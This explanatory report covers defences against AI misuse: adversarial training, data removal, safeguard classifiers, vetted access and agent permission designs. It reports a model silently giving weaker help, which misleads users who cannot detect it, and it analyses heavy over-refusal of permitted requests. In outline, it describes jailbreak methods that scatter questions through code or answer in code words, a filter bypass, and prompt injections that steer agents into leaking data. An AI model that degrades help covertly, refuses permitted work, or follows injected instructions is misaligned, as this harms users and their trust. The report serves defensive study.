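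If generalisation is the problem, more data should help. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) compared networks trained on subsets of different sizes and found that reaching a given robust accuracy takes far more examples than reaching the same standard accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019), Zhai, Cai and colleagues point out that a model can learn to give stable answers from unlabelled examples, and they improved robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10 this way. The method in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses an ordinarily trained model to label the extra images, then trains the robust model on both the original and the newly labelled images.

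None of this contradicts the theorem, which holds even for a classifier with unlimited data. These papers instead reject its assumption that the limit lies in the task itself and not in the number of examples. However, *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves for two simple kinds of data that their remedy of adding examples can at first widen the gap in standard accuracy between robust and ordinary models. This fits what Tsipras and colleagues saw as their training sets grew.

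On the image benchmarks, Yang and colleagues seem to be right that a perfect classifier, both accurate and robust, is possible. But Tsipras and colleagues are still right about much of what happens in practice. Even where a perfect classifier exists, a trained model may get part of its accuracy from fragile features, and it loses that part when training forces it to stop using them.

### Language models trained against attacks

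Attacks on language models change text instead of pixels. An attacker may reword a harmful request, set it in a story or add a string of characters found by computer search. Text has no equivalent of a limit on how much each pixel may change, because one extra word can make a harmless request harmful, while a complete rewrite can leave the meaning intact. Researchers therefore train on some families of attack and test on others.

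*MixAT* (2025) trained models on reworded harmful requests and also slightly shifted the numbers that represent the words inside the model. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to rewrite harmful requests until a target model answered them, then trained the target to refuse the successful rewrites. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) trained GPT-5-Mini to follow the developer's instructions over the user's when the two conflicted, while an attacker model kept generating new conflicts.

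| Study | Model | Success of attacks | General ability | Harmless requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MixAT* | Qwen2.5-32B | 100% → 7.5% | Knowledge 81.1 → 80.7; conversation 85.4 → 70.3 | 98.8% → 47.2% answered |
| Markasserithodi and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 → 0.27 | Conversation 7.4 → 5.5 | 44.4% answered after training |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-5-Mini | 36.2% → 11.7% | Science 83 → 83; chat 71 → 66 | 91% → 90% handled correctly |

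The attack figures measure different things. The first is the share of 40 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks worked. The second is an average score, where 0 is a refusal and 1 is a convincing, detailed harmful answer. The third is the share of tasks on which paid human attackers succeeded. They made more attempts per task against the trained model.

This training barely lowers scores on knowledge and science tests. Most of the loss in the two open models is in open-ended conversation and in responses to harmless requests that sound dangerous. The model that Markasserithodi and colleagues trained refused none of 100 everyday prompts. It answered 96 percent of harmless questions about public figures and privacy, but only 8 percent of questions that were harmless because they were about a game or a story.

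The weak features in the theorem suggest why training against attacks can lower ordinary accuracy. A question about how to kill a guard is harmless if it concerns a video game, so a mention of the game is useful evidence. But an attacker can add the same mention to any request. A model trained against such attacks learns to disregard the mention, so it may mistake the harmless question for a harmful one.

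Markasserithodi and colleagues defend these refusals by citing earlier research in which 98 percent of the attack prompts in circulation used some kind of pretence. A developer would instead need to know what share of requests involving pretence are attacks, which could be tiny if many novelists and players use the model.

Guo and colleagues avoided most of the extra refusals by including training tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing it counts as a failure. When they left these tasks out, average robustness rose from 94.1 to 95.7 percent, but helpfulness in sensitive conversations fell from 77.3 to 61.3 percent. The other two projects also trained on harmless examples, but mostly everyday ones, so using borderline examples probably matters a lot. Differences in the models' size and earlier training may also explain part of the gap in results.

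The variety of attacks used in training also matters. When Markasserithodi and colleagues repeated their training with rewrites from a single existing attack method, the average attack score fell by 29 percent instead of 43 percent. *MixAT* also lets developers multiply the learned change to the weights by a chosen factor after training. Larger factors stop more attacks, but factors above 1 also cause many more refusals, much as a larger β lowers accuracy in TRADES.

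In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. *PIPETTE* (2026) tested two small models on 97 harmless agent tasks after training them against such attacks. Depending on the training method and data, Qwen3-4B's success rate fell from 61.9 percent to between 49.5 and 60.8 percent, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's fell from 40.2 percent to between 15.5 and 29.9 percent. In every comparison, reinforcement learning lowered success rates less than training the model to imitate fixed answers, which agrees with what Fu and colleagues found for refusal training.

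Google DeepMind used adversarial training on Gemini 2.5, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports no unacceptable loss of ability. The main evidence is a high score on a public leaderboard, which can't isolate the training's effect because the new model had also improved in other ways. Across six tests, the average success rate of attacks fell from 89 percent on Gemini 2.0 to 42 percent on 2.5. For a set of attacks prepared against Gemini 2.0, the rate fell from 92 to 18 percent. But when the researchers let one attack method adapt to Gemini 2.5, it succeeded 94.6 percent of the time in a test with a calendar tool that the training had not covered.

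## Withholding dangerous abilities from users

Training a model to refuse usually leaves the dangerous ability in place, so developers add defences that do not depend on refusals. They can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns the skill, put a filter between the model and its users, or reserve the full model for people they have vetted. Each method also withholds the ability from some people who would have used it for good.

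### Removing material from the training data

Data removal matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computers. Users can leave out the developer's filter and undo the model's refusals with a little further training, but it is harder for them to add knowledge the model never learned. Baptista notes in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) that once the files have spread, the developer has less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards.

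*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports a controlled comparison of 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without documents relevant to biological weapons. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects. They also held up well against up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the missing subject, which is the obvious attack on an open model. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so a search tool could supply some of what the filtering had removed.

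In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published a comparison on a model several hundred times larger, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model is open-weight and has about 3 trillion parameters, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during that extra training. Moonshot traced the rise to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. Maier remarks that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, though security exercises are fairly close to deliberate training in hacking.

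Moonshot then measured the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives scores for Kimi K3 and for an open model from the rival developer DeepSeek:

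| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

Without the removal, the extra training would have added 57.2 points to K3's score. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. Some security material may have been missed, but most of the remaining gain probably came from training that made the model better at programming in general.

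Whether that counts as success depends on the aim. Moonshot had the modest aim of not letting its open weights "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and it says the model remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The removal also put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model instead of above it. But for a company whose servers run unpatched software, a freely available model that solves 81 percent of such tasks is almost as worrying as one that solves 90.5 percent.

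The harmless use that Moonshot gave up is harder to measure. K3.1 Pro is clearly still a strong programmer, scoring 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent. Only a comparison with the version trained without the removal would show whether and how much the removal lowered that score. The 9.5-point loss applies equally to criminals and to security staff who write exploits to test their own systems.

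### Why dual-use knowledge resists clean removal

Knowledge is often dual-use, meaning that the same facts serve both harmful and beneficial ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives two examples from medicine. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. A developer who deletes every document on growing pathogens or isolating toxins also deletes part of what a model needs to help with vaccines and drugs.

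A capable model can also work out things it was never taught. Most of the knowledge needed to write an exploit is ordinary programming knowledge, such as how a program stores data in memory and what happens when an input is longer than expected. A developer can remove hacking tutorials from the training data, but can't remove this knowledge because a programming assistant needs it. In biology, Anthropic asked its most capable models to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. The result is promising for gene therapy, which uses such viruses to deliver genes, but worrying because the same ability could help someone modify a dangerous virus.

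Facts that appear in a limited set of documents, such as the details of a particular pathogen, should therefore be easier to remove than skills that come from general competence. *Deep Ignorance* and Moonshot's test fit that pattern, but they differ in too many other ways to prove it. Shah and colleagues warned that nobody had completely removed a dangerous ability, and that still holds for Kimi.

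Removal also affects every user, so a developer can't restore the missing knowledge for one trustworthy hospital without training another version of the model. A filter leaves the ability in place and lets the developer decide case by case when to allow its use.

### Thresholds and base rates

The filter is a safeguard classifier, so the developer has to choose the threshold at which it acts. Decision theory gives a simple rule for that choice. Let p be the probability that a request is misuse, H the harm done by answering a misuse, and c the cost of blocking a harmless request. Blocking is the better choice when

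p × H > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (c + H)

If a developer thinks one misuse is as bad as 9,999 wrongly blocked requests, it should block any request with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of misuse, including requests it is 99.9 percent sure are harmless. That isn't irrational, but it will baffle the people whose requests are blocked. The ratio of H to c is the kind of exchange rate the weighted sum needs, and better engineering cannot determine it.

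Even a very accurate filter flags mostly harmless conversations if misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are misuse, and its filter detects 95 percent of misuses:

| False-positive rate | Misuses flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are misuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.38% | 95 | about 38,000 | 1 in 401 |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 5,000 | 1 in 54 |

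The numbers are invented, but the two false-positive rates match figures that Anthropic has published for its filters. At the higher rate the service blocks 400 harmless conversations for every misuse it stops, and at the lower rate about 53. Better detection hardly changes this. If a filter caught all 100 misuses at the lower rate, 98 percent of the conversations it flagged would still be harmless. For half of the flagged conversations to be misuse, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.001 percent, or one harmless conversation in 100,000.

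So a flag is very weak evidence that a user means harm. Closing the account of everyone who triggers the filter would punish dozens or hundreds of innocent people for each guilty one. Passing the conversation to a weaker model or to a second, more careful check does far less harm.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures on such filters. Its paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version, which guarded against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of principles about what to allow, such as recipes for mustard, and what to block, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude used the list to write many artificial requests and answers. The researchers then had these translated into other languages and reworded in the style of known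 jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. They trained one classifier on requests and another on answers, and added harmless questions from a contractor to reduce false positives.

Anthropic first built a prototype and offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of the 183 active participants found one in more than 3,000 hours. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computation to be practical. Anthropic tested a revised version with 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86 percent of the time against Claude alone and 4.4 percent of the time with the classifiers. The revised version increased computation by 23.7 percent and refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

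The success rate and the refusal rate are both less certain than they appear. The rise in refusals was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which was not statistically significant. The 4.4 percent success rate was measured on prompts written in advance, whereas a determined person can keep trying. In a week-long public test, 339 people who had each got past at least one question made more than 300,000 attempts. During the last two days, four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

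*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack that still worked. In one, the attacker scatters a forbidden question through harmless material, such as the functions of a computer program, and asks the model to put the pieces together. In the other, the model answers in code words, for instance calling a chemical a "food flavouring", so a classifier that checks only the answer does not flag it. Such attacks also make the model less accurate. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2 percent normally, but 49 percent under one such attack and 32.3 percent under another.

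The researchers' answer was an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with the request. Paid attackers found serious jailbreaks less than half as often per attempt, but the classifier needed 50 percent more computation than the first generation. To bring that down, they built a cascade. A cheap classifier checks everything, and only exchanges that it finds suspicious go on to an expensive one. If the first costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and a share e of the traffic goes on to the second, then

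average cost = c₁ + e × c₂

The first-stage classifier can flag too readily, because a false alarm there leads to a second check, not a refusal. In the researchers' first cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and e was about 10 percent. The first stage therefore accounted for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10), or 77 percent, of the total, so any large further reduction had to come from that stage.

They replaced it with a linear probe. While the main model writes, it produces many internal numbers for each token, which are normally discarded after use. The probe multiplies these numbers by learnt weights and adds up the results to give a score for harmfulness. In the paper's example, this takes about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier, so c₁ is practically zero. Training on scores averaged over 16 tokens keeps one odd word from setting off an alarm.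 When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. This works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First generation, rebuilt for comparison | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
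| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small model first | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in computation is relative to the researchers' own exchange classifier, which uses the most computation of the four. Relative to the first generation, the reduction is about 29-fold. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports roughly 1 percent extra computation, down from 23.7 percent. Over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. At those rates, the 10 million conversations in the example would lead to about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals.

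Anthropic also describes the refusal rate as 87 percent lower than before, but that compares it with the original 0.38 percent. Compared with the rebuilt first generation's 0.073 percent, it is about a third lower. The researchers accepted slightly more refusals of harmless requests than in the two intermediate systems in exchange for a much lower cost. It is uncertain whether the final system is also the most secure. Attackers found only one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts, but one event is too few to rule out a true rate as high as the first generation's. The case for the new design rests on its cost, which is definitely lower.

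An average over all traffic also doesn't show which users are refused most often. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If all 5,000 false positives in the example fell on 100,000 conversations about chemistry, chemists would have 5 percent of those conversations refused, and everyone else would have none refused.

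### The Fable 5 case

In June 2026 Anthropic applied filters of this type to a much wider range of subjects. It had judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking for general release, and had given it only to selected defenders and makers of critical software in a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June it released the next model under two names: Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity filters lifted, for the Glasswing partners, and Claude Fable 5, with a full set of filters, for the public.

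When a classifier detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Another filter screened for attempts at distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly", and that they triggered in under 5 percent of sessions. That is up to 100 times the weapons filter's rate of 0.05 percent. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since a session can contain many requests and some of the flags were correct, and an answer from Opus 4.8 is much better than no answer.

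Users soon complained about false positives. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology blocked, which gave other users earlier access but left biologists with the weaker model for most biology questions. The company later explained that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

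A different safeguard caused more anger because it was hidden. Anthropic disclosed in the model's technical documentation that Fable 5 would give less effective help with developing frontier language models, without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's reasoning that attackers can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it ship quickly with very few false positives.

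mkotlikov, in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, objects that the two kinds of mistake do not cost the same. Someone who sees a block can look for help elsewhere. Someone who gets a silently weakened answer can't tell it from a hard problem or a badly worded prompt, and may waste days on it. The objection is a good one. In terms of the threshold rule, hiding the safeguard lowers the number of false positives but raises c, the cost of each.

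Anthropic gave way within two days of the launch and made the safeguard visible, with the same switch to Opus 4.8 as in the other filters. It called its original decision "the wrong tradeoff" and told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred the company to drop the restriction.

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learnt of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the filters. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to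 exploit the vulnerability.

When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's older Kimi K2.7. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed only routine defensive work. The filter had been blocking that work as part of what the company calls a safety margin, which covers requests that are probably harmless but close to dangerous ones. An attacker who gets slightly past such a filter gets help with requests in the margin, but not with the dangerous ones.

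Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. If its account of the bypass is right, this final trade was poor on technical grounds, because programmers lost some use of the model to block help that attackers could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing the bypass as minor, though the tests on other models support that description. In exchange, the company got its whole product back after nearly three weeks.

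Anthropic has since proposed that developers score jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they enable, how easily someone can turn them into a real attack and how easy they are to find. The Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first criterion. An agreed scale could have given the company and the government a way to discuss how severe the bypass was before anyone shut the service down.

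### Later refinements and what they cost

The filters became less intrusive over the summer. In August Anthropic reported that it had rewritten the biology classifier's constitution with expert advice, spelled out harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. Switches to a weaker model on biology questions fell by about 85 percent. Ordinary questions about symptoms and test results now mostly got through, while the filter still flagged questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design. This is mostly a gain in precision, which makes the model more useful at the same level of security.

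The change in cybersecurity had more mixed causes. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports about 60 percent fewer interventions per session for users of its programming tool than with Fable 5. Part of the reduction came from a new rule that lets the public use the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. Requests to find vulnerabilities used to be blocked, so the new rule would have reduced interventions even if the classifier had not improved.

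Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from the same release, are one model with different safeguards, so comparing them gives a rare direct measurement of how much filters reduce ability. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests general programming rather than hacking, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent. Some of the five-point gap may be chance, but filters that hand tasks to a weaker model will lower a score.

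Filters can also reduce customers' privacy. An attacker may spread a project over many requests that each look innocent, and checking one exchange at a time will miss the pattern. With Fable 5, Anthropic therefore began to keep all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including that of business customers. It promised not to train on the data and to log every time an employee looked at it. After complaints, it designed a system in which businesses store the records on cloud infrastructure they control and, by default, do any human review themselves. Until that was ready, it let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. Reducing some of the privacy loss this way took development work with more than 100 customers.

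### Access for vetted users

A filter uses only the conversation, so it cannot tell a locksmith from a burglar if both ask the same question. Vetting adds information about who is asking. Under the threshold of 1 in 10,000 given above, the developer should block a question about a virus if 1 in 1,000 of the anonymous people who ask it mean harm, but should answer it for members of vetted laboratories if only 1 in 100,000 of them do. The decisions differ because the base rate of harmful intent is lower among vetted users, even though the developer's values and classifier are the same.

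Anthropic runs two such schemes, the Cyber Verification Program for security teams and the Life Sciences Verification Program for researchers in biology and medicine. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply for advanced cyber capabilities on that model and several others. Each scheme relaxes only the filters that get in the way of the applicant's work, so a biologist in the life-sciences scheme still faces the cybersecurity filters. OpenAI has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. A member who also applied to Anthropic's scheme describes the two as similar in a post on bubbles.town.

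Vetting protects against strangers, but not against a vetted employee who turns dishonest or a thief who takes over an approved account. It also restricts legitimate users outside the scheme. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to some organisations in the United States. In biology, Anthropic had enrolled its first participants while other researchers in biology and chemistry were still limited to its less capable Opus models. A student, a small charity or a laboratory in a country without an agreement may wait a long time or never qualify.

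Knowing who the users are can also preserve access when something goes wrong. During the June suspension, a group of approved US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, five days before the public got Fable 5 back.

### Do the limits hurt defenders?

Attackers and defenders of software both start by finding flaws, so a filter that blocks the search leaves some flaws in place that a defender would have repaired. Anthropic's own history supports this complaint, since it described the work its filter had blocked as routine defence and later decided to allow it. Fable 5.1 still hands several defensive tasks to weaker models. These tasks include penetration testing (in which a company has its own systems attacked to see whether they hold) and scanning compiled programs for flaws, which matters to anyone who uses software without having its source code.

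Vetted access resolves only part of the complaint. A bank's security team can apply, but a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software may not know the scheme exists. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help here because they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This argument is reasonable, but attackers can use the same models to search those systems for ways to break in.

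Open models also limit what a closed developer can achieve by withholding abilities. A criminal whom Fable turns away can download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3 and run it with no filter. Restricting closed models therefore matters only for abilities that open models lack. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. The institute warns that open models' hacking skills create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

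On those figures, withholding an ability gives vetted defenders a head start of a few months. This can help a great deal if they use the time to repair software that millions of people rely on, and it can help more if the developer admits them quickly. It does little to protect software that nobody in the programme is checking.

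## Permissions, approvals and isolation for AI agents

Filters control what a model tells its users, but an agent can also read their files, run programs and spend money on their behalf, so its developer must decide what it may access. Every permission makes the agent more useful both to its owner and to an attacker who takes control of it.

Attackers usually try to take control of an agent through prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell which parts to obey. Training helps, but attacks that adapt to the trained model can still succeed, as one did against Gemini 2.5. Developers therefore also try to limit the damage a hijacked agent can do.

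### Three permissions that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three things an agent must have for an attacker to steal data through it: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An assistant with none of them would be safe from this kind of theft, but it could do very little.

Suppose an agent can read s private sources, takes in text through u channels that strangers can write to, and can send information out through e outbound channels. An attacker needs one of each to steal data, so there are s × u × e possible routes. With 5 sources, 4 input channels and 3 outbound channels, there are 60 routes, and a fourth outbound channel adds 20 more. Some routes are easier to exploit than others, but the product shows why one new feature can add many routes, and why closing every outbound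 channel stops theft however much the agent reads.

Consider an agent that reads a user's email and books travel. It can open the mailbox and a scan of the user's passport, it reads messages from strangers and hotel websites, and it can send email and pay. While it looks for a room, it might open a hotel page with hidden text that tells it to email the passport scan to a stranger, or to book an expensive room that the user can't cancel. The user could remove any one of the three permissions:

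| Permission removed | Tasks lost | Attacks that disappear | Attacks that remain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private data: no mailbox or stored documents | Finding trip details in old messages, filling in passport numbers | Theft of mail and documents | A hotel page can still steer the booking |
| Untrusted text: only the user's requests and an airline's price database | Reading a hotel's reply, comparing reviews, booking anything outside the database | Nearly all prompt injection | Tampering with the database |
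| Power to act: no sending, paying or live web pages | Making bookings, rebooking at night after a cancellation | Theft and fraudulent bookings | False advice, such as an invented flight cancellation |

Live web pages belong in the last row because a request for a page can send stolen data out. Which row limits the agent's usefulness least depends on the user. Someone who wants holiday suggestions barely needs the agent to have the power to act, but that power is most of what someone needs if they want the agent to deal with cancelled flights overnight.

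Narrowing a permission often works better than removing it. If an agent that books travel can pay only airlines on a company's list, up to £500 a trip, it can still book most flights and is of little use to a thief. But somebody has to write that list and keep it current, and the agent will fail when the only available flight costs more than £500.

OpenAI offers something close to the last row as a setting called Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It switches off live browsing, agent mode, deep research and file downloads, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*. Browsing still works on stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* describes the blocks as deterministic, meaning they hold even when an injection has completely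 fooled the model. OpenAI says in the same announcement that most users don't need the setting. Lockdown Mode doesn't protect against false advice, since an injection in a stored page or an uploaded file could still affect the accuracy of an answer, according to an OpenAI warning that Willison (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Help*.

### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, a design that researchers published in 2025, tries to keep all three permissions while stopping untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two language models. One of them, the planner, sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but never an email or a web page. Asked to book the Lisbon hotel that a colleague called Maya recommended, if it costs less than £300, the planner would write a program like this:

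```
message = find_email(sender="Maya", topic="Lisbon")
hotel = extract("name of the hotel", message)
price = look_up_price(hotel, nights=2)
if price < 300:
    book(hotel)
    send_email(to="Maya", text="Booked: " + hotel)
```

The second model, which has no tools, carries out the extract step. If Maya's message contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the instruction may well mislead this model, but the program has no step that forwards anything. The instruction can at most change the value of "hotel".

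A false value can still do harm, so the software that runs the program also tracks where each value came from and checks it against security rules before every action. A rule might forbid the agent to email private data to anyone not allowed to read it. Such a rule would not detect that the agent had booked the wrong hotel at a plausible price. The injected text can also determine which branch of the program runs, for instance by causing the program to extract a hotel that costs more than £300.

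Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office software, banking, Slack and travel booking, and 35 goals that an attacker tries to achieve through planted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), which introduced CaMeL, reported that it completed 77 percent of the tasks and used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent, which completed 84 percent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as eliminating nearly all the benchmark's attacks.

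A newer study, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), found a larger loss in teams where one agent passes parts of a job to specialists. On 112 industrial-maintenance tasks, giving every agent its own CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points.

Most failures occurred because the planner must commit to a program before it has seen any data. If Maya writes that the hotel is full and her cousin has a spare room, an ordinary agent can write to the cousin, but the program has no step for that. Stronger models anticipate more of these developments, which probably explains their smaller losses. Better planning won't help with a request such as "do whatever Maya's email asks", because the user wants the email to determine the actions. A user who decides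 to trust Maya must also trust anyone who breaks into her account.

Teams of agents also opened a gap in the defence. When the first agent pasted text from a web page into its instructions to a second agent, the second agent's planner treated the text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed the gap by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. They measured attacks on a version of AgentDojo that they had adapted for teams, with 949 attempts per model and set-up:

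| Model | Attacks that succeed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With separate channels too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The separate channels reduced success on the maintenance tasks by only another 3.2 points. Flash Lite completed only about a quarter of the ordinary tasks and would have struggled with an attacker's tasks too, so its low figure is not a sign of strength.

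On the figures in the last row, a developer who uses GPT-5.5 with CaMeL would give up task success and gain no measured security. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks in the benchmark may be too weak, and cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every frontier model. CaMeL mostly offers such a developer assurance, in Krueger's sense. The argument that an injected instruction can't add a step to the program covers attacks that no tester has thought of, whereas a score of zero covers only the attacks in the test. But the argument assumes that the software tracks every value correctly, and other researchers have found cases in which CaMeL's current software doesn't.

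### Approval prompts and approval fatigue

A developer can also have the agent ask the user for approval before each risky step. For a long time, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asked by default before it ran a command or changed a file. People who answer such prompts all day stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

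A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97 percent of an agent's requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97 percent of them. An experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers provides better evidence of carelessness. Partway through a coding session, the organisers replaced one approval prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. People may do better at work, since the testers' own files were not at risk, but that difference less easily explains why the rejection rate fell during a session.

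Many users avoid permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips every permission check, and nearly half of active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance. Most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. If users switch off a strict default, a milder one that they would keep may protect them better.

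Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3 percent of single actions. Some of that difference must reflect users' preferences, since a safe plan may still not be what they wanted. Even so, users probably pay more attention to one request to approve a plan than to many requests to approve its steps.

A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can reach only certain files and network addresses, so it can run most commands without asking for permission. Anthropic reported in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 percent in its own use. But sandboxes need upkeep because each new ability has to be configured, and a task that requires the open network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

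### Classifiers that approve actions

Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, uses a safeguard classifier to handle approvals. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Reading files and editing them inside the project require no check. Other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go through a fast filter that outputs only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

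Anthropic published error rates for both stages:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real unauthorised actions missed | Artificial data thefts missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

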